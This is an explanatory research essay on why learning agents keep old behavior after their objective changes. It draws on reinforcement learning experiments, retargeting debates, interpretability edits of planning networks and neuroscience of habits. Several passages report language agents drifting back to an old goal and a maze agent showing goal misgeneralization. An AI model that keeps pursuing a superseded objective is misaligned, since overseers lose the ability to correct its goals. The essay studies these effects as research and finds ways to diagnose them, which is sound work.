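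The result changed when the switch was rare in the original games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it. The key kept earning rewards, and training reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The training method compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, so a model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Runs with about 35 such groups had a 50% chance of learning to switch, compared with 10% for runs with 10 groups and 90% for runs with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare to learn. The figure of 35 applies only to this puzzle and training method, and the largest of these models had 85 million parameters, far fewer than the agents in the other experiments.

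The goal in these puzzles is always to leave the room, and the agent sees the key fail. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent abandons a method that has stopped working, whereas devaluation tests whether it stops pursuing an outcome that is no longer wanted, without new experience. The result still suggests why reinforcement learning increased persistence in the shop. If training rarely includes situations in which the task contradicts the obvious next step, the agent has few chances to earn a reward by following the task.

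### Telling weights from history

These experiments suggest that two things may make a language agent persist in its old actions. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which store its learned tendencies. The second is the history in its context, the text it reads before each action. A researcher can change either one and keep the other fixed. In a devaluation test, a rat has memories but no transcript of its earlier presses to read, and an experimenter can't give it another rat's past without changing its habits.

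Erasing the trading history changed only the context, so it showed that the history contributed to drift. Letting a new model take over GPT-4o mini's run showed that a history can start drift in a model that had not drifted on its own, although models differed in how readily they followed it. Testing a model on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning changed only the weights. But those inputs still contained earlier actions, so fine-tuning may have taught the model either a particular action or a general tendency to continue the pattern in its history. The goal reversal does not separate the effects of the history and the weights, because a model that kept seeking profit may have been following its history or a preference for profit learned in training. A run with the new goal and no history would help distinguish these explanations.

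An experiment at the fork could distinguish all three possibilities. A researcher fine-tunes two copies of a model on series of trips, for the same number of steps. One copy trains only on series in which left always has the larger reward. The other trains on series in which the better branch changes from trip to trip, so neither going left nor repeating the last turn works. Each copy then reads that the reward is now 0.25 for left and 0.5 for right. In half of the tests, its context also contains ten earlier left turns, made when the reward for left was 1. It makes one choice and receives no reward, as in an extinction test.

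| Training | History | If the weights store "go left" | If any model copies its history | If training teaches copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | None | Right | Right | Right |
| Mixed | Ten left turns | Right | Left | Right |
| Left only | None | Left | Right | Right |
| Left only | Ten left turns | Left | Left | Left |

Real results would be probabilities, and more than one explanation could be partly correct. With 400 varied scenarios in each row, a difference between 10 and 20 percent left turns would be about four times its standard error. The researcher would also need to repeat every condition with the old rewards, to check that each copy still goes left when left is better. The researcher should also ask each copy, in a separate conversation, which branch now has the larger reward. A correct answer rules out a failure to understand the text, much as Adams and Dickinson checked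 that their rats had learned to avoid the food.

The fix depends on the cause. If the conversation history contains the old goal, the user can start a new conversation with the new task. This also deletes useful facts, and a summary that keeps them could also keep the old goal. If the model's weights store the action, a new conversation won't help, and the model needs different training. If training has taught the model to copy earlier actions from its history, a new conversation helps at first, but the problem can return once the agent has built up another history and the task changes again.

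### Does written reasoning count as planning?

Many language agents write out reasoning before they act, but this does not guarantee that they plan. Liu and colleagues tested a simple form of such reasoning by training Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task. Persistence still rose between step 20 and step 800 in all three simulations. In one household case, the trained model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the old recording.

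An agent can restate its task without planning, which requires predicting the results of actions and comparing them. In the training examples, a correct restatement always came before a suitable action, so the model could learn to produce both without learning that the task should determine the action. The restatement may then be as habitual as the action. An agent that has learned how long to reason may also skip comparing actions when a situation looks familiar.

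Fuller reasoning seems to help some agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the reversed goal only with extended reasoning. But extended reasoning did not help it when it took over a drifted run that involved a change of goal. Arike and colleagues found weak evidence that the reasoning in a run's history also matters. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, although most differences were not statistically significant.

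Arghal and colleagues looked for plans inside the maze agent by training small networks to predict its next moves from its internal activity. The networks predicted the first move correctly 42 percent of the time before the agent wrote out its reasoning and 66 percent of the time afterwards. They predicted sequences of five or more moves better before the reasoning than after it, but even before it they got all of the first five moves right only 7 percent of the time. This suggests that the agent had a rough plan before it wrote anything, and that the written reasoning mainly helped it settle on the next move. The results don't show that either the plan or the reasoning caused the agent's actions.

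A researcher could test for this by editing the agent's reasoning. Suppose that at the fork the agent has written that left gives a reward of 0.25 and right gives 0.5, but has not yet drawn a conclusion. The researcher swaps the two numbers and lets the agent continue. If its choice changes with the numbers, the written comparison influences the action, and the reasoning is at least part of how the agent plans. If the agent turns left either way, something other than the comparison determines its choice, even if the reasoning looks sensible.

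## Does learned behavior help or hinder giving an agent a new objective?

A designer who changes an agent's objective usually wants to keep its abilities, and doing both is called retargeting. Many of those abilities are cached behavior. Deleting every cache would remove the old objective, but the agent would then have to relearn everything. AI safety researchers disagree about how much cached behavior can serve a new objective, and therefore about how hard it would be to retarget a capable agent.

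### Pointing a search at a new target

John Wentworth argued in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that giving an agent a new objective could be simple with very good tools for reading and editing the inside of a neural network. People would find the agent's internal search and its internal concept of the goal they want it to have, then set the search to pursue that concept.

The proposal assumes that the agent has a concept matching the intended goal and that its search can take different goals, as a route planner can take different destinations. Wentworth grants that either assumption could be false, and that people would still have to choose a good goal. He also expects that designers would have to reset the goal repeatedly during training, while the search is still forming. But if the method worked, it would eliminate the risk that training gives an agent a different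 goal from the intended one.

Rohin Shah doubted the second assumption because a model able to perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would then be deciding which plans to consider. An agent learns heuristics for this while it pursues the old goal. A new goal would change which of these plans it picks, but the best plan for that goal might not be among them. The guided search at the fork has this problem when its prior for the right branch is very low.

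Shah also objected that the proposal needs nearly complete knowledge of the network. Other safety methods could make some use of a tool that reveals only part of what a model computes, but he thought retargeting could not.

### Which heuristics carry over

The argument turned to a standard search method called A*, which finds a short route by always extending the partial route with the lowest total of:

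steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

A heuristic estimates the distance to the goal, and a good one saves the search from exploring most of the map. Shah argued that such estimates are specific to one environment and one goal, so a designer who changed the goal would also have to replace the estimate. Wentworth replied that a program can generate estimates automatically by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit. From a square three steps west and four steps south of the exit, that distance is 5. If the exit moves, a stored table of distances to the old exit becomes useless, but the program can still use the straight-line rule to get a new estimate because the rule depends on the environment and not on the goal.

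A commenter on Wentworth's proposal gave a less favorable example. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search with heuristics that estimate whether a move will help to win. If someone told it to maximize its number of pawns, those heuristics would no longer help. Neither would its endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces, and someone would have to compute new ones. (Taken literally, the new goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain more. Keeping as many as possible until the end would make the same point.)

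Both examples are correct, and both agents contain some of each kind of heuristic. The chess engine's routine for listing legal moves would work for any goal, and a maze agent may well have memorized the way to one exit. The disagreement is about how much of an agent's ability depends on heuristics for its old goal. Shah argued that if the whole agent is one search with one goal, training would strongly favor heuristics for that goal. Wentworth was considering an agent that calls the same search repeatedly for different subgoals. Its search has to stay general, and a designer would replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah replied that he saw no strong reason for the method to fail on such an agent, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

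The commenter with the chess example also expected specialized heuristics to multiply an agent's speed, so a retargeted agent could pursue its new goal but would lose to agents built for their goals. Another replied that pursuing a good goal slowly might be enough if there were little competition.

### Could anyone retarget a person?

Shah expected that it would not be easy to retarget an adult human's search, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. As evidence that people have a search that accepts new goals, he listed tasks one man had handled in his job, such as finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he said most people rarely use this search and "mostly just operate out of cache".

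The list shows that a person can plan for an unfamiliar goal, but not that the rest of their behavior will follow the plan. For instance, changing the goal of someone's search would not stop her from absentmindedly turning toward her old address, because no search controls that turn. But the man with the list could find housing so quickly partly because he had habits that serve almost any goal, such as knowing how to make a phone call or write an email. The human case therefore supports Wentworth's view that people can take on new goals, and Shah's view that changing the goal of a search is not enough.

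### Slower to correct, slower to go wrong

Planning is a form of direct optimization, which works out a response to the agent's current situation. Amortized optimization, which includes amortized inference, relies on a mapping the agent learned in advance. An amortized agent therefore tends to stay close to the behavior it learned in training, while a direct optimizer can, with enough computing time, do something it has never done before. This means that relying on learned responses slows down both corrections to an agent's behavior and sudden changes for the worse.

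The fork shows this trade-off. Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.95 for left and weighs reward against that prior with λ at 0.2, as in the inference account. Someone enters a reward of 0.25 for left. The agent now goes right on 16 percent of its trips, whether the entry is correct or a typing error. If the entry is correct, an agent that follows it on every trip gains 0.25 per trip compared with always going left, while the agent with the prior gains only 0.04. If left still pays 1, the agent that follows the entry loses 0.5 per trip and the agent with the prior loses 0.08.

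The prior reduces the gain and the loss by the same factor, so it helps only if the entry is wrong more than a third of the time. If following a wrong entry lost 50 instead of 0.5, that threshold would fall to about one entry in 200. Resistance to a new objective is therefore most useful where an error would do much more harm than a delay, provided people notice the error before the agent adapts to it.

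This doesn't make amortized agents safe in general, since they can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Experiments with a puzzle game suggest that a network trained to respond quickly can also learn to search internally.

### Four kinds of cache

Whether a cache hinders the agent depends on what it stores. The next table shows what an agent relying on each kind of cache would do at the fork after each of two changes. In the first, the reward on the left falls to 0.25. In the second, the reward stays at 1 but a barrier blocks the left path. In both cases, someone has told the agent about the change, but it has not made another trip since.

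| What the cache stores | Example | Reward on the left falls | Left path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | "Turn left" | Goes left | Goes left |
| Values for one goal | 1 for left, 0.5 for right | Goes left | Goes left |
| Skills without a goal | How to follow each branch | Depends on what selects the skill | Depends on what selects the skill |
| Predictions of future states | Turning left leads to the left end | Goes right | Goes left |

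The last row describes a compromise between caching and planning, in which the agent caches predictions about the future. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these predictions with a world model. An agent can use a world model to answer almost any question about the future, given enough time, whereas cached predictions let it answer only certain questions, but quickly.

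The best-known cache of this kind is the successor representation. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state if it continues to behave as it does now. It can learn these numbers from prediction errors, as a model-free learner does, except that the errors concern visits instead of rewards. To value an action, the agent multiplies the expected visits by the current rewards:

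Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R(x)

M(s, a, x) is the expected number of visits to state x after taking action a in state s, and R(x) is the reward in x. The sum runs over all states. The full version gives later visits less weight. At the fork, turning left leads to one visit to the left end, and turning right leads to one visit to the right end.

| Situation | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
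|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Left |
| Reward on the left falls to 0.25 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Right |
| Left path blocked | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Left |

The agent adapts to the new reward without another trip because it stores rewards separately from expected visits. It doesn't adapt to the barrier right away, because it has cached the prediction that turning left leads to the left end. With a learning rate of 0.1, it has to walk into the barrier seven times before the expected number of visits to the left end falls below 0.5. A planner would go right as soon as its world model included the barrier.

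*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) applies the same distinction to the classic animal experiments. Devaluation and latent learning experiments change rewards, while detour experiments block a path. An animal with only a successor representation would pass the reward tests and fail the detour tests. Passing a devaluation test therefore doesn't prove that an animal or an agent plans. Russek and colleagues also describe two extended versions of the successor representation that handle detours better. One recalculates the expected visits when the agent makes a choice, and the other updates them through replay.

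The stored predictions are also limited because they assume that the agent keeps its old policy. Suppose the right branch splits further on, and the agent has always taken the path to the 0.5 reward, so its expected number of visits to the end of the other path is 0. If a reward of 2 appears there, the agent still values the right branch at 0.5 and turns left for a reward of 1.

Listing every state is impractical in a large environment. Successor features instead predict how much of a few chosen features the agent will encounter, and a new objective gives each feature a new weight. Suppose the features are food and red flags, and that going left leads to 1 unit of food while going right leads to 0.5 units of food and one red flag. An agent that goes left when only food counts can switch to going right, without practice, when only flags count. But if flags were not among the features, no weights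 could express the new objective. Designers who expect to change an agent's objective therefore have to decide early which features it should predict.

### Editing plans inside trained networks

Wentworth's proposal requires a search that people can find and change. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that model-free training can produce one. The paper studies an agent with no separate world model that plays Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activity to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan, with routes growing forward from the boxes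 and backward from the targets. The plan became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent extra time before its first move.

They then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. In each level, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for a direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from untrained probes.

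| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, untrained probes | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore influences what the agent does. But the edits changed only the route, and the goal was still to push every box onto a target.

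*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined how a network of the same type builds its plans. It identified 59 "path channels", layers of activity laid out like the game board, that hold the planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for 37 other channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain most of the difference. Some of the network's connections start a path next to a box or a target, and others extend it one square at a time until it meets an obstacle. Strengthening the extending connections by a factor of 1.4 allowed an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board.

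The connections that extend paths resemble the heuristics Wentworth described, because they encode how things move in this environment and could work for a target anywhere on the board. The agent's preference for short routes, another part of the objective, would be much harder to change. The agent learned it because each step in training reduced its reward by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path channels. The agent usually picks the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target as the paths grow. The preference is part of how the search runs, so a designer who wanted to remove it would have no number in the plan to edit, which supports Shah's view.

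Researchers have had partial success editing the goal of a simpler agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner, a case of goal misgeneralization. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, predictions of the network's choice based on three distances were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close.

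About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. They removed the cheese and raised one of 32,768 activations, at the position of a square they had chosen. The agent often went there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability per step of taking the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Control was still far from complete, since at 0.695 per step an agent would finish a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3 percent of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour.

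Putting real cheese on the chosen square steered the agent there better than any edit did, so the network must have tracked cheese in other ways that Mini and colleagues had not found. Incomplete knowledge of a network can therefore help somewhat with retargeting, contrary to Shah's objection, but it gives incomplete control. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. The agent's old tendency to head for that corner seems to have remained active, helping when it agreed with the edited goal and interfering when it didn't.

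### Targets that move, and targets nearby

A cache can interfere more once an action is under way. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) reports tests in which a robot had to grasp an object that moved to a new position. The robot succeeded 95.77 percent of the time when the object moved before the robot started, but only 19.58 percent when it moved 48 steps into the movement, although each attempt allowed 400 actions. The average distance between the object's new position and the predicted grasp point rose from 23 to 136 millimeters. The tests don't identify the cause inside the policy, but the behavior resembles an option that runs to its end even though the choice that started it is outdated.

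Stored experience can also help a planner with a new goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner that scores each imagined future by its distance from the goal may not move, even if all its predictions are correct. This can happen when a wall stands between the agent and the goal, so that every short plan around the wall first leads further away. Straight-line distance, which Wentworth used as an example of a heuristic for any goal, is misleading here unless the search looks far enough ahead. The remedy is to give the planner a nearer target, taken from recorded experience. With the same world model and planner, agents then reached goals they had otherwise missed, and searching longer for the final goal helped less. The recordings help because they contain places the agent can reach, whatever it was trying to do at the time.

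### Training the old behavior away

Instead of editing a network, a designer can train it further on the new objective, but this doesn't always remove the old behavior. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their old behavior after a second round of training that never included their first goal.

Old behavior can also persist for a long time when the new training does cover the right situation. An agent that stores a policy directly often learns by a policy gradient, which raises the probability of an action according to how much this would raise the expected reward. Let p be the probability of going right at the fork. After the reward on the left falls, each trip changes the logarithm of the odds of going right by an average of:

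2α p (1 − p) (0.5 − 0.25)

If p is close to 0, the change is tiny, because the agent hardly ever goes right and so rarely finds out that right is better. A designer could instead show the agent examples of going right and train it to imitate them. Each example changes the same quantity by 2α(1 − p), which stays large when p is small. With α at 0.1, the two methods differ greatly:

| Probability of going right after the old training | Trips needed with reward | Examples needed with imitation |
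|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 500 | About 20 |
| 0.01 | About 2,200 | About 28 |
| 0.001 | About 20,000 | About 40 |

These figures show how long it takes until right is as likely as left. Longer training on the old objective makes the agent much slower to learn from reward, but only a little slower to learn from examples. So whether cached behavior survives later training depends on the method as well as the amount. But imitation requires the designer to know the correct action and supply examples for every situation where the old habit matters.

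### When a network loses its ability to learn

An agent may also learn a new objective slowly because its network has become worse at learning anything. *AltNet* (2025) uses the term plasticity loss for this gradual decline in the ability to adapt to new information. The precise cause is unknown, but plasticity loss tends to occur with inactive neurons, growing weights and a reduced ability to represent different functions.

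Growing weights could be one cause of plasticity loss. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 percent but a weight of 1 by only 1 percent, so the same training signal has less effect on larger weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two results of plasticity loss. A network may fail to fit its new training data, or it may fit them but do poorly on new inputs. The paper proposes raising the learning rate again when it has effectively become too small. This would also help an agent change an ordinary habit, because its cached values would adjust faster.

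Another remedy is to reset part or all of the network. Some methods keep several networks and reset one at a time, so the agent doesn't lose everything at once. After a change of objective, a reset may not help if the replay buffer still contains the old rewards, because the reset network will learn the old objective again.

Experiments on plasticity often keep the objective fixed, so they don't show how much plasticity loss contributes to old behavior persisting after the objective changes. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks at different noise levels. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, especially when observations were noisy. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value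 learning was a bigger problem than plasticity loss, so an agent that fails to learn hasn't necessarily lost its plasticity.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, slowly increased all new rewards during training, which gives recent experience more influence and may keep neurons active. Average results improved by 11.5 percent on 30 Atari games and 18.5 percent on eight simulated robot tasks. The method would not be a safe remedy for an outdated objective. Suppose an agent at the fork has stopped going right, and its stored reward for that branch is 0.5. Once inflation has doubled new rewards, the left branch appears to give 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the agent has no reason to leave it.

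When an agent is slow to learn a new objective, the cause may be a strong habit or plasticity loss, meaning the network has lost some of its ability to learn. To tell which, a designer can train a new network to copy the old agent's behavior, then train both networks on the new objective. Both start with the same habit, so if the copy learns faster, the old network has lost plasticity. If both learn equally slowly, the habit is the more likely cause, and resetting the network while preserving its behavior would not help.

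### When to keep a cache

Keeping a cache helps most when the new objective requires the same skills in the same environment, and when something other than the cache determines which goal they serve. Following a branch of the fork, extending a path in Sokoban and predicting where a turn leads all remain useful if only the rewards change. Training on many goals makes such reusable caches more likely, because a heuristic that serves only one goal then earns less reward. Keeping a cache is also more worthwhile when new experience is difficult or risky to gather, as for a robot that could damage itself while relearning how to move.

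A cache hinders the agent when it stores the choice itself or a value that applies only to the old goal. It also hinders when the best behavior for the new goal requires reaching states the agent rarely visited. The prior then favors other actions, the successor representation predicts no visits to those states, and a learned world model may be wrong about what would happen there.

Most agents contain both kinds of cache, so a designer has to decide which parts to reset. One way to decide is to train three copies of the agent on the new objective: one with everything intact, one with only the stored choices and values reset, and one with everything reset. Comparing the total reward each copy collects while learning shows how much each kind of cache helps or hurts. If the branches of the fork are long and difficult to follow, the second copy should do best, because it can already walk to either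 end and no longer prefers the left.

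## How far the brain can guide the design of agents

A designer who wants to find an old objective in an agent can look in the places where neuroscientists have looked for habits. How much to trust the comparison depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Brains have two separable processes, one for habits and one for goal-directed action.
2. An action that survives outcome devaluation comes from the habit process, which relies on cached behavior.
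3. Artificial agents face the same limits that led brains to divide the work.
4. The way the two processes interact in the brain therefore predicts how agents persist in old behavior.

### Are there two processes?

The best evidence for two processes is that damage to neighboring parts of the striatum has opposite effects on devaluation tests. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gremel and Costa on healthy mice. The mice pressed a lever for the same food in two settings with different reward schedules, and their pressing was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in the other. The same animal can therefore have both kinds of control over the same action.

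It is less clear that these processes are the model-free and model-based learning of computer science. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue that each label covers several processes, some of which fall under both. For example, learning from reward also depends on working memory. Someone who repeats an action only because they remember that it was just rewarded is neither acting from long practice nor planning. Learning also depends on how the brain divides the world into states.

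Brain recordings support this criticism. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues write in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that model-free and model-based signals appear in largely overlapping circuits, most of which experiments have linked to goal-directed action. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in two parts of the rat striatum followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. A world model needs to learn from that kind of error.

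Some psychologists reject the division between habitual and goal-directed control. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Hommel in which a single system chooses whatever suits the person's current goals. One of those goals is to act quickly and easily, which favors practiced actions. In a model by O'Reilly and colleagues, one component proposes an action, another predicts its outcome, and a third accepts or rejects it. When speed matters most, the third component accepts the first proposal, which is usually a familiar action.

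*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends the division between habits and goal-directed actions with evidence from several fields, including direct tests for hidden goals, that habits operate independently of goals. Single-system theories would also have to explain why the two kinds of brain damage have opposite effects. There is good evidence that habits and goal-directed actions depend on partly separate circuits, but only weak evidence that there are exactly two processes or that one of them stores values.

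### What a failed devaluation test can mean

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food may be acting from habit. Watson and colleagues point out that it may also be confused, may never have learned which action earns which food, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped coming. Researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between two groups, but small experiments often miss real differences.

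People who seem to act from habit may also know more than the test reveals. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that alternative tests consistently found knowledge of outcomes that could have controlled the seemingly habitual behavior. The strength of the devaluation matters too. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts the action that earns it. Making people less hungry for the outcome left this tendency intact, but complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. A designer can make a similar mistake at the fork by reducing the reward too little. If the reward on the left falls from 1 to 0.6 and left is still the better branch, an agent that keeps going left has not failed the test.

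### Habits that store no value

Even a real habit may not be a cached value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits record only how often an animal has taken each action in a situation. Apart from scaling, the rule is:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ c(a) − H(s, a) ]

H(s, a) is the habit strength of action a in state s, and c(a) is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. Reward does not appear in the rule. A separate goal-directed controller learns the value of actions, and an arbiter sets how much each controller contributes to the choice. Taking an action strengthens its habit whichever controller was responsible for it, so an action that the goal-directed controller chooses often enough becomes a habit.

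In one simulation, Miller and colleagues rewarded action A half the time and action B never, then swapped the reward rates after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon preferred B. The habit kept favoring A long after the swap, until the agent had consistently chosen B. Miller and colleagues report that the model also reproduces insensitivity to devaluation, the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form, and the tendency of people and animals to repeat choices regardless of reward.

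Suppose an agent at the fork has always gone left, so the habit strength is 1 for left and 0 for right, and the reward on the left then falls to 0.25. A habit and a cached value would both still send the agent left at first. Further trips to the left keep the habit strength of left at 1, despite the lower reward, and only trips to the right weaken it. With α at 0.1, the habit favors right after seven trips to the right, while a cached value with the same learning rate favors right after eleven trips to the left.

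If the agent adds the two controllers' scores with weights w and 1 − w, it turns right only when the planner's weight is above 80 percent. The threshold was two thirds when the cache held values.

How to change a habit also depends on whether habits are based on value or repetition. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains that relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change a habit if habits are based on value. Replaying old trips with corrected rewards would then work. If habits are based on repetition, the agent has to practice the new action.

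Watson and colleagues noted a lack of direct experimental evidence for the model, but some has appeared since. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and this response shrank as the mouse learned which movement went with which sound. The response grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound, but it did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

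The term in square brackets above should behave this way, because it is large when an action is unexpected and small when it is routine. When the researchers artificially triggered dopamine release there, the mice became more likely to repeat the action paired with the sound. But the mice could not learn from this signal which action earned a reward. The signal seems to consolidate what they have begun to learn from reward. Also, a learned response to a sound is not necessarily a habit that persists after its outcome loses value.

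Evidence also comes from a study of people, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024), which varied how often participants made a response independently of the response's value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to measures based on value.

Balleine and Dezfouli object that value still matters at the level of whole sequences. They cite an experiment in which rats learned two action sequences. Devaluing a food did not reduce the single actions, so these seemed habitual. But it did reduce how often the rats performed the sequence that earned that food. If repetition alone controlled the sequences, the rats should have continued both. As a compromise, repetition could join the steps together while a goal-directed process still selects the sequence.

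Artificial agents store both values and past choices. In AlphaZero, the value network stores values and the policy network stores the choices made by the search. A language model fine-tuned on recorded actions also learns which action follows a situation, without estimating reward. It is therefore closer to Miller and colleagues' account of habits than to Daw and colleagues' account.

### Five attempts to create habits in people

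The classic sign of habit formation is that longer training makes an action less sensitive to devaluation of its outcome. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce this effect in healthy people. In each experiment, they compared shorter with longer training by devaluing one outcome and then testing people without feedback. In the first, people pressed pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one side.

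| What people worked for | People | Shorter and longer training | Evidence that length made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

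The last column gives Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit a model in which training length did not change the effect of devaluation than one in which it did. Values above 3 count as moderate evidence for no change, and the two values near 1 are close to neutral. The value of 0.71 slightly favors a change, but the people with the most training in that experiment were no less flexible than those with the least. The snack experiments repeated the only earlier study to find that longer training made people less flexible, by Tricomi and colleagues, which had 31 participants.

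People may still have habits despite these results. Participants still made some responses for devalued outcomes. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short, since one diary study found that an everyday habit takes 66 days to form on average. Tricomi's participants also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. Practice did strengthen the interference in Frölich and colleagues' experiment, which put people under time pressure.

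Averages may also hide habits. Watson and colleagues describe a study in which the group as a whole looked goal-directed, even though about two thirds of participants responded equally for devalued and valued food. The other third responded much more for the valued food.

De Wit and colleagues favor another explanation, that these tests mainly measure goal-directed control. They cite two studies in which people who planned more in a separate choice task also adjusted better to devaluation, but the strength of their model-free learning made no difference. If this explanation is right, a failed test shows that planning did not control the action but gives little information about what did.

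The effect of long training may not be reliable in animals either. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) mentions recent failures to find it. Fine-tuning made language agents more persistent in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the rat experiments support that finding less than the resemblance suggests, so it should be judged on its own data.

### Caches that pass for planning

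An agent can pass a test of planning by looking up stored answers instead of planning. It can use the successor representation, which stores expected visits to each state separately from rewards, or it can store values for more finely divided states.

Suppose that during training the reward on the left switches between 1 and 0.25 in long runs, while the right always gives 0.5. An agent could treat "left gave 1 last time" and "left gave 0.25 last time" as two states of the fork and store separate values for each. It would then turn right after a single trip that gave 0.25, and an observer who expected an ordinary cache to need eleven trips would conclude that the agent was planning. Only a change outside its training distinguishes this agent from a planner. If left still gives 0.25 and someone announces that right has fallen to 0.1, a planner that uses this information goes left, while the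 agent with cached values still goes right because it has no state for this case.

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed that this problem affects the two-step task, a standard test of planning. In the version that Giannone and colleagues describe, people choose between two rockets that usually fly to different planets, one red and one yellow, and look for a reward where they land. A planner who wins on the red planet after a rare flight there should switch rockets. But a fixed rule of taking the rocket that usually goes to red after a win on red produces the same switch. An animal with thousands of trials could learn this rule as a habit.

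In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used model-free learning to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries information from one step to the next, on many rounds of the two-step task. They gave it no separate world model. After training, the network adapted to new rounds much as a planner would, even though its weights no longer changed. It may have learned something like a world model in its activity, or a good set of rules for this kind of task, but we cannot tell which from its choices in the task alone.

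A devaluation test is therefore most informative the first time a subject takes it. This matters for agents trained on many changes of objective. They may handle every familiar kind of change by lookup, which is quick and useful, but fail when a designer changes something that stayed fixed in training.

### What thinking costs a brain and a machine

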